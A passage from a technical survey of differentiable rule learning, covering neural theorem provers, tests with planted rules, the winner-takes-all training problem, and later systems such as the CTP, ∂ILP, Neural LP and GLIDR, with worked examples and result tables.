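The neighbour rule has exceptions, since neighbouring countries can lie in different regions, but it is the rule needed for S2. For S3, NTPλ learned the longer rule, which goes through a neighbour's neighbour, with a confidence of only 0.32.

The templates supplied much of the answer, so these rules are a smaller achievement than they appear. For S1, the prover received three copies of p(X, Y) ← q(X, Z), q(Z, Y), which can be filled in only four ways because the data has two predicates. For S3, it received a template with exactly the three conditions that the task requires. The published rules were also selected examples, and nobody has a list of the true rules for real data, so nobody can count how many a learner missed.

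### A test with planted rules

To get such a list, de Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, generated artificial data and inserted a known rule. Their main datasets had five predicates. Each one-argument predicate was true of a randomly chosen half of the constants, and each two-argument predicate was true of a quarter of the pairs. They then picked a rule such as P0(x) ← P1(x), P2(x) and made its head true wherever its whole body was true.

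The prover received three copies of the correct template, so it only had to find the predicates. De Jong and Sha trained it 50 times on each type of rule. Rule recall here is the share of runs in which at least one of the three copies decoded to the planted rule.

They also tested how well the prover predicted held-out facts that followed from the planted rule. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a true fact scores higher than a corrupted one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

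| Conditions in the rule | Arguments per predicate | Rule recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

For rules with two conditions, a recall of 0.02 to 0.04 is about what chance would produce. Five predicates can fill the three places in such a rule in 125 ways, so three random attempts would find the planted rule in 2% to 5% of runs, depending on whether the order of the conditions matters.

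Increasing the data from 50 constants to 800 raised recall for two-condition rules only from 0.00 to 0.02. Using fifty copies of the template instead of three raised it to 0.06 but greatly reduced precision. Recall stayed at 0.02 without the shortcut of keeping only the best few matches for a condition, so the shortcut was not the problem. Even one-condition rules became harder to find as the number of predicates grew, with recall falling from 0.58 with three predicates to 0.34 with ten.

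### How a wrong proof wins

De Jong and Sha trace the failure to the way the prover assigns credit. They illustrate it with the rule HasSibling(x) ← HasBrother(x), which the prover has to learn from the template B(x) ← A(x). The training data contain HasSibling(Emily) and HasBrother(Emily). When the prover hides HasSibling(Emily) and tries to prove it, there are two obvious candidates:

- The rule proof matches HasSibling with B and HasBrother with A.
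- The direct proof matches HasSibling with HasBrother and uses no rule.

If the direct proof has the higher score at the start, only that proof receives a gradient, just as a direct match to a fact could outscore the grandfather rule in the earlier example. HasSibling and HasBrother move closer together, B and A stay where they were, and the rule never forms. De Jong and Sha call this pattern winner-takes-all.

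The resulting prover is good at predicting who has a sibling, because everyone with a brother gets a high score. But the similarity between "brother" and "sibling" is symmetric, so it also supports the conclusion that Emily has a brother because she has a sibling. The rule doesn't allow this inference, since the sibling may be a sister.

This kind of shortcut can also explain the fairly good predictions for rules with two conditions. Suppose the prover has moved P0 close to P1 and ignores P2. With one-argument predicates, each condition holds for half of the constants. When P0 is false, three combinations of the conditions are equally likely, and P1 is true in one of them. The prover would then rank a true fact above two thirds of the false ones and level with the rest. Counting ties as half, the ROC-AUC would be 0.83, close to the measured 0.81. With two-argument predicates, each condition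 holds for a quarter of the pairs, and the same calculation gives 0.90, close to the measured 0.89.

If the winning proof depends on early luck, the starting vectors should matter a lot. De Jong and Sha tested this by taking the template copy that started closest to the planted rule and moving its vectors even closer.

| Starting distance | Recall, one condition | Recall, two conditions |
|---|---|---|
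| unchanged | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% of the original | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 75% of the original | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 50% of the original | 1.00 | 0.90 |

So the prover can represent a rule with two conditions, and training usually completes the rule from a good start but almost never from an ordinary random one. *Logical Rule Induction and Theory Learning Using Neural Theorem Proving* (2018) had already reported a similar problem, in which training got stuck unless the random start was very close to the correct rules.

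Across runs on one-condition rules, the scores of the two proofs at the end of training had a correlation of −0.85. In some runs the rule proof's score rose while the direct proof's rose only slightly, and in the others the direct proof's score rose while the rule proof's stayed low. This is better evidence that the direct proof is the cause of the missed rules than the initialisation test, which is not enough on its own.

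### Sending gradients to more proofs

As a remedy, de Jong and Sha propose adding up the loss over several proofs of a fact, so that a proof with a low score at the start can still improve. They tried two ways of choosing the proofs. Top-2 takes the two with the highest scores. ALL-PATH takes the best proof of each type, where the type is the sequence of facts and rule templates that the proof uses. In the HasSibling example, the direct proof and the rule proof are different types, so ALL-PATH gives the rule proof a gradient from the start, even if the direct proof scores higher. The combined method takes the best two proofs of each type.

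| Planted rule | Original NTP | Top-2 | ALL-PATH | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 condition, 1 argument | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 conditions, 1 argument | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 2 conditions, 2 arguments | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 3 conditions, 1 argument | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

When the loss included three proofs of each type instead of two, recall for rules with three conditions rose to 0.64, the best result for rules of that length. This improvement from a small change is strong evidence for the winner-takes-all explanation.

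Finding the right rule also improved the predictions. For two conditions with one argument, ROC-AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.96 and mean reciprocal rank from 0.04 to 0.27. A researcher who saw only the ROC-AUC of 0.81 would have had no reason to suspect that the rule was missing.

De Jong and Sha conclude that the improved prover can learn from as few as 11 facts that follow from the rule, but its recall was only 0.16 with 11 facts, rising to 0.64 with 21 and 0.90 with 43. Planting a second rule with two conditions cut recall from 0.92 to 0.47. The improved prover did better than the original when the planted rule had exceptions, but in all of these tests it was given the correct shape of the rule.

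In *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) built each rule vector as a weighted average of the vectors of known predicates, so their prover learns only the weights. With five known predicates and vectors of 100 numbers, a rule with two conditions needs 15 weights instead of 300 free numbers. This also keeps each rule vector within the region that the known predicates span, although it can still end up halfway between two of them.

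### Accuracy and rule recovery in other tests

A prover that predicts well may still have learned the wrong rule, or no rule. Other researchers have found the same with different data and learners.

*RuDaS* (Cornelio and Thost, 2019) tested four systems on 120 generated datasets, most of which contained several rules that depended on each other. The systems were: FOIL, a symbolic learner from 1990; AMIE+, which searches large collections of facts for frequent patterns; Neural-LP, a differentiable learner that does not use backward chaining; and the NTP, which again received the necessary templates. The rule score in the table compares the learned rules with the true ones and is 1 if every true rule has an exact counterpart. F1 combines the share of derived facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the rules derive.

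| System | Accuracy | F1 | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| AMIE+ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Neural-LP | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| NTP | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The system with the lowest accuracy had the best rules. Accuracy is misleading here because it counts every atom that the predicates and constants can form, and almost all of them are false. With ten two-argument predicates and 50 constants, there are 25,000 possible atoms, so a learner that derived nothing would still be right about nearly all of them. Only 10% of the facts derived from the NTP's rules were correct.

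These datasets lacked some facts and contained irrelevant ones. The NTP's rules did no better on datasets without these defects, where the facts they derived and the facts they should have derived overlapped by only 5%. The defects therefore do not explain the NTP's poor result. Confidence did not help pick out the good rules. When Cornelio and Thost searched for the best confidence threshold for the NTP, they found that it was zero, which accepts every rule.

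More recent work has the same problem with accuracy. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) compared its differentiable rule learner with an earlier one, DFORL, on artificial data generated from known rules. In the 14 settings without wrong labels, ANDRE recovered the correct rules in 11 and DFORL in 2. On the simplest rule, DFORL's test accuracy was 0.84 or 0.85 in every setting, whether or not it had found the rule. ANDRE's accuracy was more informative, because for each of the three rules, the system failed only in the setting with the least data, where its accuracy was clearly lower than in the other settings for that rule.

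ANDRE's results on Countries show that a good rule can be barely more accurate than a bad one. Sharifi and colleagues list seven rules for locatedIn, all about 99.3% accurate. The correct rule that locatedIn is transitive scores 99.30%. The plainly wrong rule that one place is located in another if the two share a neighbour scores 99.28%. Four other rules also score 99.28%, so this is probably close to the score for answering "false" every time.

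Some newer learners recover most of the rules that researchers plant in test data. In *What Comes Next and Why*, Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026) tested their system, RULES, on event sequences generated from sets of 20 rules, each with one to eight conditions. In a shopping example, such a rule predicts that a customer will buy a motherboard if they bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago. RULES starts with soft conditions and gradually sharpens them into yes-or-no tests. The rules it learned closely matched true ones, and it correctly found no rules in ten datasets of purely random events. But it missed some of the planted rules and often replaced a long list of conditions with a shorter one. The extracted rules can also vary from run to run, depending on the starting values.

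In *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a symbolic learner had to identify graphs that contained at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. It found combinations that correspond to this rule, such as a grid with a wheel. GraphTrail, a method that extracts rules from an already trained network, did not. But the learner's predicates were identified only by number, so the researchers had to work out which shape each one stood for, and several stood for the same shape.

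*Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to propose rules instead of searching for them by gradient descent. A differentiable logic network then checks the rules against a few labelled pictures and returns feedback to the model. On Sudoku boards made from three collections of handwritten characters, the system consistently produced rules logically equivalent to the correct ones. However, Sudoku's rules are widely known and may have been in the model's training data, so this is weak evidence that the method could discover an unfamiliar rule.

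None of these newer systems proves queries by backward chaining with soft unification. Their results show that gradient descent can recover planted rules in other designs, but not how well a neural theorem prover would do on the same data.

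## Limiting which rules the prover tries

The neural theorem prover (NTP) tries every rule on every goal, which is too slow for large knowledge bases and long proofs. Two later versions try fewer rules. The greedy NTP keeps only the facts and rules closest to the goal, and the conditional theorem prover (CTP) generates a few rules for each goal.

### What it costs to try every rule

Suppose a prover has R rules with two conditions each and can apply rules two levels deep. It first applies all R rules to the query. Each rule produces two new goals, which makes 2R goals, and the prover applies all R rules to each of them:

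rule applications = R + 2R × R = R + 2R²

This comes to 7,260 applications with 60 rules and 10 with 2 rules. A third level would add 4R³ applications, which is 864,000 for 60 rules and 32 for 2.

The formula assumes that each variable takes a single value. In practice Z can take many values, and the prover must prove the second condition separately for each. With ten values of Z, the number of applications rises from 7,260 to 39,660.

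The NTP had 60 rules for the Nations data. Only 20 of them had two conditions, so searching two levels would mean trying rules 4,860 times, still ignoring the ban on using a rule twice. The 2017 experiments avoided most of this work by allowing only one rule before a proof had to end in facts.

Facts add to the computation, because the prover also compares every goal with every fact. Minervini and colleagues give the example of Freebase, a public knowledge base with over 637 million facts.

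### The greedy NTP

The first attempt to make the prover more efficient limited only the facts it considered. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) used an approximate search to find the fact nearest to each goal and ignored the rest. This saved enough memory to train on WordNet, a database of English word meanings, with 112,581 training facts. The prover classified 65.7% of the test facts correctly, compared with 68.3% for a simple link-prediction model. Some of the rules it learned were sensible, but it also gave a confidence of 0.998 to the rule that X has Y as a part if Y is similar to X.

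The greedy NTP, from 2019, uses an exact search for facts. A query's score depends only on its best proof, so when a fact proves a goal directly, dropping the worse matches changes neither the score nor the gradient. The search index is sometimes slightly out of date because the system rebuilds it only every ten batches.

In a longer proof, however, the nearest fact can be the wrong one. Suppose Abe has two sons, Homer and Herb, and the goal is fatherOf(Abe, Z). The facts about both sons match perfectly. A prover that keeps only one may continue with Herb and then find no good match for parentOf(Herb, Bart). Keeping several facts reduces this risk.

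The greedy NTP also limits which rules it tries, grouping them by template and keeping those in each group whose heads are closest to the goal. This is a heuristic, since a rule with a slightly more distant head may have conditions that are much closer to the facts. If one rule's head is 0.2 from the goal and its worst condition is 1.5 from the nearest fact, its proof scores 0.22. Another rule with distances of 0.3 and 0.4 would score 0.67, but a prover that kept only the rule with the nearest head would never try it.

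While preparing their comparison, Minervini and colleagues found that a faulty evaluation function had inflated the 2017 results. After correction, the plain NTP's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.60 to 0.35 on Kinship, from 0.75 to 0.61 on Nations and from 0.88 to 0.80 on UMLS. They did not publish corrected figures for ComplEx or NTPλ. If the same function scored those models, their results are also too high.

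On larger data, the greedy NTP did best where rules could help. FB122, a part of Freebase with 91,638 facts, comes with 47 rules, which the greedy NTP did not receive. On test facts that follow from these rules, it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977, compared with 0.887 for ComplEx. On the other test facts, it scored 0.313 and ComplEx scored 0.329. On WN18, a version of WordNet in which many facts are reversed copies of others, the two models tied at 0.942. On WN18RR, which leaves out those copies, the greedy NTP scored 0.434, a little below ComplEx and further below Neural-LP's 0.463.

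### Why a hard cut-off is difficult to train through

Suppose the greedy NTP keeps the five top-ranked rules from a group, and the rule required for the proof ranks sixth. That rule takes part in no proof, so its vectors receive no gradient. Moving its head slightly closer to the goal would not change the loss unless the move lifted the rule into the top five. The rule can enter the top five only if updates to other vectors happen to raise its rank, for instance by moving the goal's vector towards it.

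This is the same difficulty as with a yes-or-no match between symbols, but for whole rules. It also makes the winner-takes-all problem worse, because a rule below the cut-off produces no proof. In the original NTP, a neglected rule still produced one, which might score highest later if the other proofs got worse.

### How the CTP generates rules

The CTP, which Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, introduced, replaces the list of rules with a module called select. Select takes the vector x of the goal's predicate and returns a rule:

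f_H(x)(X, Y) ← f_1(x)(X, Z), f_2(x)(Z, Y)

The functions f_H, f_1 and f_2 compute the vectors for the head and the two conditions. The prover then unifies the head with the goal and proves the conditions as before, using select to generate new rules for each condition. The user still chooses the pattern of variables, and can get several rules per goal by adding several select modules. The constants in the goal don't affect which rules are generated, so grandparent(Abe, Bart) and grandparent(Abe, Lisa) get the same rules.

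There are three versions of the functions. In the linear version, each one multiplies x by a matrix of learned numbers and adds a learned vector:

f_i(x) = W_i x + b

For example, suppose the vector for grandparent is (1, 0) and the vector for parent is (0, 1). If f_H leaves x unchanged while f_1 and f_2 swap its two numbers, select turns the goal grandparent into the rule grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y). Similar goals get similar rules. If the goal's predicate is grandpa, with vector (0.9, 0.1), the predicates in the rule's conditions have the vector (0.1, 0.9). That vector is at a distance of 0.14 from the one for parent, so the conditions match parent with a similarity of 0.87.

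A linear function can return any vector, including one far from every known predicate. The attentive version returns a weighted average of known predicates instead:

f_i(x) = α E, where α = softmax(W_i x)

The rows of E are the vectors of the known predicates. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If W_i x is (3, 0, 0) for the predicates parent, sibling and child, the weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the weighted average of the rows is close to the vector for parent. The greedy NTP could also build its rules from weighted averages, but its weights were fixed after training, whereas here they depend on the goal. In both models, averaging reduces the number of learned values when there are few predicates.

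Neither version stores a list of rules. A reader who wants to see them has to feed in a goal and decode the output, because the matrices themselves reveal little. Minervini and colleagues added the memory-based version to make the rules easier to inspect. It stores n rules and computes one weight for each:

f_i(x) = α M_i, where α = softmax(W x)

One matrix M_i holds the heads of all n rules, another holds their first conditions, and a third holds their second conditions. Row 4 of the three matrices, for example, makes up the fourth rule. Select applies the same weights α to the head and the conditions, so it weights whole rules and doesn't mix the head of one with the conditions of another. A reader can decode each stored rule as in the original NTP, but the prover uses the weighted average of the stored rules. If two stored rules have a weight of 0.5 each, the rule in the proof lies halfway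 between them and may match neither.

The weights also make the choice of rules trainable. Softmax gives every stored rule a positive weight, so each rule contributes to the result and can receive a gradient. The CTP still scores a proof by its worst match and a query by its best proof, but the gradient from that one match now reaches all the rules that contributed to it.

### Training speed and link prediction

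Minervini and colleagues compared the training of CTPs and greedy NTPs on small family graphs from the CLUTRR dataset, where the task is to infer how two people are related. The CTPs had five select modules, and the greedy NTPs had 32 rules, of which they kept 5, 7, 9 or 11. All three versions of the CTP reached almost perfect training accuracy in fewer than 300 steps, but the greedy NTP never did, even after careful tuning.

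Minervini and colleagues suggest the hard cut-off as the explanation, and it fits the mechanism. But the systems also represent rules differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the cut-off. Fitting the training data is also a weaker test than answering new questions, though the CTPs did well on larger family graphs too.

The link prediction results for each CTP are averages over ten random starts. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for Countries S3 and the mean reciprocal rank for the other datasets. The NTP figures are the corrected ones, and the greedy NTP figures are for the better of its two versions. MINERVA learns by trial and error to move from fact to fact towards an answer.

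| Dataset | NTP | Greedy NTP | CTP | Neural-LP | MINERVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S3 | 56.7 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| Kinship | 0.35 | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| Nations | 0.61 | 0.658 | 0.709 | not reported | not reported |
| UMLS | 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.852 | 0.778 | 0.825 |

The CTP's clearest gain in accuracy over the greedy NTP was on Nations, where it generated two rules per goal, compared with the original NTP's sixty. On Kinship and UMLS, the CTP and the greedy NTP had nearly the same accuracy. The CTP therefore needs far fewer rules without losing accuracy. The comparison does not include ComplEx or other black-box models.

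These results don't show that the CTP finds the right rules more often, because Minervini and colleagues did not measure rule recall. They published only samples of decoded rules, at least one of which is plainly false.

### Language models as a source of rules

Since 2020, several systems have kept the idea of choosing or generating rules for each goal, but most rely on pretrained language models instead of learning rules from true and false atoms. *DeepProofLog*, which learns to score the possible steps of an exact proof, is closer to the original approach.

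Arabshahi and colleagues had already trained an LSTM to pick the next rule in a backward chainer. The LSTM learned from records of successful proofs, which show the correct rule at every step. This training avoids the winner-takes-all problem, but someone must first supply both the rules and the proofs.

*Braid* (Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci, 2020) described a symbolic reasoner that generates rules during the proof to fill gaps in its knowledge. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) developed the idea into a system that answers school science questions from about 9,000 stored sentences. Given a statement to prove, NELLIE first looks for a stored sentence that implies it. If it finds none, a language model proposes pairs of simpler statements that would together imply the original, about 100 pairs per call. Other models filter out invalid pairs, and a Prolog program tries to prove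 the statements in the remaining pairs in the same way. As in the NTP, a proof's score is the score of its weakest step.

NELLIE answered 71.4% of the questions in one test set correctly. Entailer, a similar system of the same size, answered 48.7% correctly with its standard settings, even though it could end a proof at any statement its language model rated as true. NELLIE's proofs had to end in the stored sentences or the question itself. Weir and colleagues checked 50 of NELLIE's proofs of correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had one incomplete step. The most common reason for a wrong answer was that NELLIE had found no proof of the right one. It also produced faulty proofs of wrong answers, often by assuming that every member of a class has a property that only some members have, as in concluding that penguins can fly because birds can.

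Unlike an NTP's rules, each of NELLIE's rules breaks up a particular sentence and has no variables, so the system doesn't build a short list of general rules that a person could check in advance. A reader can only inspect the proof of each answer.

Other systems receive the rules in plain English along with the question. In *LAMBADA* (2022), a language model decides which rule applies to a goal and uses it to split the goal. Lee and Hwang (2024) found in *SymBa* that this method does not keep variables consistent across a rule's conditions. Given the rule that Charlie is cold if someone is young and round, LAMBADA could accept one person who is young and another who is round. The same flaw would break the grandparent rule, where both conditions must refer to the same Z.

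In SymBa, an ordinary symbolic prover runs the proof. It calls the language model only when it can't prove a goal. The model then looks in the text for a fact or rule that would help and translates it into logic. The prover accepts the translation only if it is well formed and unifies with the goal. With GPT-4 Turbo, SymBa scored 84.3% on a true-or-false version of CLUTRR, against 73.8% for LAMBADA. On a set of school arithmetic problems, SymBa scored 63.8% and LAMBADA 0%, because LAMBADA cannot pass intermediate results back up the proof. But SymBa also missed valid proofs. On a set of logic puzzles, it correctly answered 59.6% of the provable questions without negation, against 73.2% for LAMBADA.

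SymBa's proofs are only as reliable as the translations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, found that symbolic solvers working from GPT-4's translations of whole problems reached the right answer 91% of the time on a dataset of simple artificial sentences but 43% of the time on law school admission questions. Their system therefore translates only sentences that fit a clear logical pattern and pass a check of their meaning, and leaves the rest in English. It works backwards from the conclusion, and they report that it beat the alternatives on five benchmarks in accuracy and efficiency. However, a language model rather than a symbolic prover carries out and checks the steps, so exact unification no longer guarantees that each step follows from the rules.

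## Differentiable rule learners that do not prove backwards

Most systems that learn rules by gradient descent do not use backward chaining. ∂ILP works forwards from the facts, Neural LP and DRUM trace chains of relations by multiplying matrices, and newer systems such as DFORL and ANDRE turn the facts into a table of truth values before training starts. All of them match symbols exactly, which rules out shortcuts such as matching two different constants like Bart and Homer.

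### How ∂ILP generates and weights rules

∂ILP, the system of Evans and Grefenstette, begins by generating every rule it may need. Its templates are looser than those of the neural theorem prover (NTP). A template specifies how many extra variables the body of a rule may contain and whether the body may use predicates that the system also has to learn, but not where the variables go. Every body has exactly two atoms, and rules cannot contain constants.

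In the earlier network of one-way links, the data give edge and the learner has to define connected. A template with no extra variable yields eight rules, including connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y), which ∂ILP writes with edge(X, Y) twice in the body. A template with one extra variable and a learned predicate in the body yields 58 rules, including connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y). These counts exclude useless rules, such as those whose head also appears in the body.

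The definition of connected needs one rule from each group, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 possible pairs. ∂ILP gives every pair a weight, and softmax turns the weights into probabilities. Training changes only these weights. Evans and Grefenstette first tried a separate weight for each rule, which would need only 66 weights here. That version got stuck on harder tasks because the conclusions of two rules for the same predicate could overwrite each other.

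### One step of forward chaining

∂ILP stores a truth value between 0 and 1 for every atom that the predicates and constants can form. Known facts start at 1 and all other atoms at 0. In each step, the system updates these values by applying all the pairs of rules to them.

Suppose the task is to learn grandparent from facts about fathers and mothers. ∂ILP can solve it by inventing a predicate, here called pred, that comes to mean "parent". Partway through training, the truth values might be 0.9 for pred(Abe, Homer), 0.8 for pred(Homer, Bart), 0.9 for pred(Abe, Herb) and 0.1 for pred(Herb, Bart). One of the candidate rules is:

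grandparent(X, Y) ← pred(X, Z), pred(Z, Y)

The step then computes grandparent(Abe, Bart) as follows:

- For each Z, multiply the truth values of the two conditions. This gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for Homer and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for Herb.
- Keep the highest value, 0.72. If the pair contains a second rule that derives the same atom, keep the higher of the two results.
- Average over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities. If this pair has a probability of 0.7 and the others yield 0.1 on average, the result is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.534.
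- Combine the result with the atom's old value by the formula old + derived − old × derived. The old value was 0, so the new one is 0.534.

If the next step derives 0.534 again, the truth value rises to 0.534 + 0.534 − 0.285 = 0.783, although there is no new evidence. This distortion disappears once the probabilities have settled at 0 or 1 and the facts are certain, because 1 + 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.

After a fixed number of steps, ∂ILP compares the truth values of the training examples with their labels, using the same kind of loss as the NTP. If training stopped the calculation after the first step, the loss for this true atom would be −log(0.534), or 0.63. The gradient then depends on how each pair compares with the average. Raising a pair's weight changes the truth value at a rate of:

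probability of the pair × (value derived by the pair − average value)

For the pair above, this is 0.7 × (0.72 − 0.534) = 0.13, so training raises its weight. The values for the remaining pairs sum to −0.13, so on balance their weights fall.

Every pair whose value differs from the average receives a gradient, whereas in the NTP only the best proof of a query does. A correct pair can therefore gain probability even while other pairs dominate the prediction. But the gradient is small if the pair's probability is small, and a rule that uses an invented predicate helps little until that predicate has a useful meaning.

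Evans and Grefenstette also tried combining the two conditions with the minimum, as the NTP does, instead of the product. The share of successful training runs fell from 96.5% to 61% on grandparent and from 100% to 44% on a version of the even-number task. It rose only on the task called Buzz, described below, from 14% to 35%.

∂ILP generates its candidate rules before training, so reading out the learned rules requires no decoding by nearest vectors. The readout keeps every rule with a probability above 0.1. On the clean tasks, training ended with all the probability on a single choice of rules unless it got stuck.

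### Twenty tasks and many random starts

The main test on clean data had 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, families and graphs. ∂ILP solved all 20, and Metagol, a symbolic rule learner, solved 17 within the same 24-hour limit. Metagol failed on relatedness, connectedness and finding cycles in a graph, because a recursive rule pattern and a cycle in the data sent it into an infinite loop. ∂ILP cannot loop this way because it takes a fixed number of steps.

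The test does not establish that ∂ILP is the stronger learner. The two systems need different templates, and Metagol's are more specific because they fix the position of every variable. Metagol can also solve some problems that ∂ILP cannot, including one about chess strategy that requires predicates with three arguments.

"Solved" here means at least some runs succeeded. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP from 200 random starts on each task and counted the runs that gave almost perfect answers on new facts.

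| Task | Successful starts |
|---|---|
| 11 tasks, including less-than, list membership and graph cycles | 100% |
| Grandparent | 96.5% |
| List length, having two children, graph colouring | 92.5% to 95% |
| Uncle | 70% |
| Being next to a red node | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, with an invented "two steps after" | 48.5% |
| Buzz | 14% |
| Fizz | 10% |

A user can compensate for a low success rate by training the system many times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% with 20 runs and almost 100% with 100. Choosing by training loss would be risky for most neural networks, which can reach a low loss by memorising the training data. ∂ILP has little opportunity to memorise, since its rules contain no constants and must apply to everything.

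Fizz and Buzz come from a children's game in which players count upwards and say "Fizz" for multiples of three and "Buzz" for multiples of five. The programmer Joel Grus had trained an ordinary neural network on the numbers from 100 to 1,024, and it failed on the numbers below 100 in every run. ∂ILP learned Fizz from the numbers 0 to 6. One of its solutions was:

- fizz(X) ← zero(X)
- fizz(X) ← fizz(Y), plus3(Y, X)
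- plus3(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), plus2(Z, Y)
- plus2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)

The names plus2 and plus3 are there to help the reader. ∂ILP itself produces labels such as pred1, whose meaning a person has to work out. Evans and Grefenstette describe ∂ILP as "doomed to generalise". The automatic test covered only 7, 8 and 9, but anyone who reads the rules can see that they hold for numbers of any size.

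For Buzz, they supplied the learned meanings of plus2 and plus3 as facts, so the system only had to discover that adding three and then two makes five. Even so, few runs succeeded. They report a success rate of 14% in the breakdown of results but 30% in the description of the experiment.

Truth values between 0 and 1 also allow ∂ILP to use uncertain input. In another experiment, a separately trained image network read two handwritten digits and passed its probabilities for each to ∂ILP, which had to learn when the left digit was smaller than the right. The researchers removed some pairs of digits from training, so that a system might see 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, but never 2 with 4. An ordinary network got worse as they removed more pairs, while ∂ILP still did well with 70% of the pairs missing.

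### Why ∂ILP stays small

∂ILP needs a great deal of memory, because it applies every pair of rules to every atom, whatever the query. For rules with one extra variable, the largest part of this is roughly:

numbers stored = 3 × atoms × constants × pairs of rules

The example with edge and connected has four constants, 33 atoms (counting one that is always false) and 464 pairs of rules, so this comes to about 184,000 numbers. With 100 constants, there are 20,001 atoms and the total rises to 2.8 billion. A predicate with three arguments would add a million atoms, compared with 10,000 for a predicate with two. ∂ILP therefore allows at most two arguments per predicate.

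The limit affects even simple tasks. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) reports that ∂ILP could not learn a rule for even numbers from a set of 20 numbers, or solve a graph-colouring task with ten objects. Backward chaining does not need to store truth values for atoms unrelated to the query, although the NTP loses much of this advantage by keeping many weak proofs.

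Evans and Grefenstette consider the need for templates the main weakness of existing rule learners, including their own. They also tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, and testing them in batches on a cluster of machines. This removed the need to write templates by hand but took a very large amount of computation.

### Neural LP and DRUM: rules as chains

Neural LP, which Fan Yang, Zhilin Yang and William Cohen introduced in 2017, and its successor DRUM can handle much larger collections of facts because they consider only rules that form a chain from X to Y. For example, the grandfather rule goes from X to Z through father and from Z to Y through parent.

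A matrix can represent each relation, with a row and a column for every constant and a 1 wherever a fact connects the two. To find Abe's grandchildren, one starts with a vector that has a 1 for Abe and 0 for everyone else. Multiplying it by the father matrix moves the 1 to Abe's sons, Homer and Herb. Multiplying the result by the parent matrix moves it to their children. In general, the score of each possible answer Y is:

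score(Y) = Σ father(Abe, Z) × parent(Z, Y), summed over all Z

One pass therefore scores every possible answer at once, whereas a prover has to try the candidates one by one.

To learn which relations belong in the chain, the system replaces each matrix with a weighted mixture of the relations' matrices. In the simplest version, the first step might be 0.6 father + 0.4 mother, and the second 0.5 father + 0.5 mother. Multiplying these mixtures covers four chains, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. With 20 relations and three steps, 60 weights cover 8,000 chains, and no one has to write the chains out in advance.

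This saving makes the weights of the chains depend on one another. The grandparent relation includes all four combinations of father and mother, so a single product of mixtures represents it well. But such a product cannot represent a relation that holds only for a father's father and a mother's mother, because any weights that include these two chains also include a father's mother and a mother's father.

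The scores also count paths. Suppose the rule is that a country lies in a region if one of its neighbours does. A country with five neighbours in Europe gets a score of 5 for Europe, and a country with one gets 1, even though both satisfy the rule. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) note in *GLIDR* that path counting and the mixing of chains make it hard to extract rules that reflect the model's behaviour.

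The chain shape rules out many ordinary definitions. Full siblings share both a father and a mother:

fullSibling(X, Y) ← father(F, X), father(F, Y), mother(M, X), mother(M, Y)

(The rule leaves out the condition that X and Y are different people.) It requires two paths between X and Y, one through F and one through M. A chain has only one path, so it can express a shared father or a shared mother, but not both.

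Sharifi and colleagues list Neural LP as fully correct on only three of ten classic small tasks: predecessor, less-than and grandparent. It scored zero on odd numbers, even numbers and father. The father task has only two positive examples, which may have been too few. The shape of the rule does not explain that failure, since "the husband of the mother" is a chain.

### GLIDR: rules as graphs

GLIDR lets any two variables in a rule share a condition, instead of requiring the conditions to form a chain. A rule with four variables has six pairs, and GLIDR provides a slot for each. For each slot, training learns softmax weights over a list of every known relation, every relation reversed, and an "always true" entry that leaves the slot empty. The rule for full siblings fills four slots and leaves the ones between X and Y and between F and M empty. The user only has to set the maximum number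 of variables.

To test a query, GLIDR keeps a list of candidates for each variable and removes those that violate a condition. For grandparent(Abe, Bart), the only candidate for X is Abe and the only candidate for Y is Bart, while Z could be anyone. Applying parent(X, Z) reduces the candidates for Z to Homer and Herb. Working back from Y, GLIDR then applies parent(Z, Y), which removes Herb. The query succeeds because every variable still has a candidate, and it would have failed if any list had become empty.

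During training, the lists contain values between 0 and 1 instead of definite members. Each slot passes a message from one variable to the other, and a variable's new value for each constant is the minimum of its old value and the incoming messages. The final score depends on the variable whose best candidate is weakest:

score = min over variables of (max over constants of the candidate's value)

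Values cannot exceed 1, so with a definite rule a country with five European neighbours scores no higher than a country with one.

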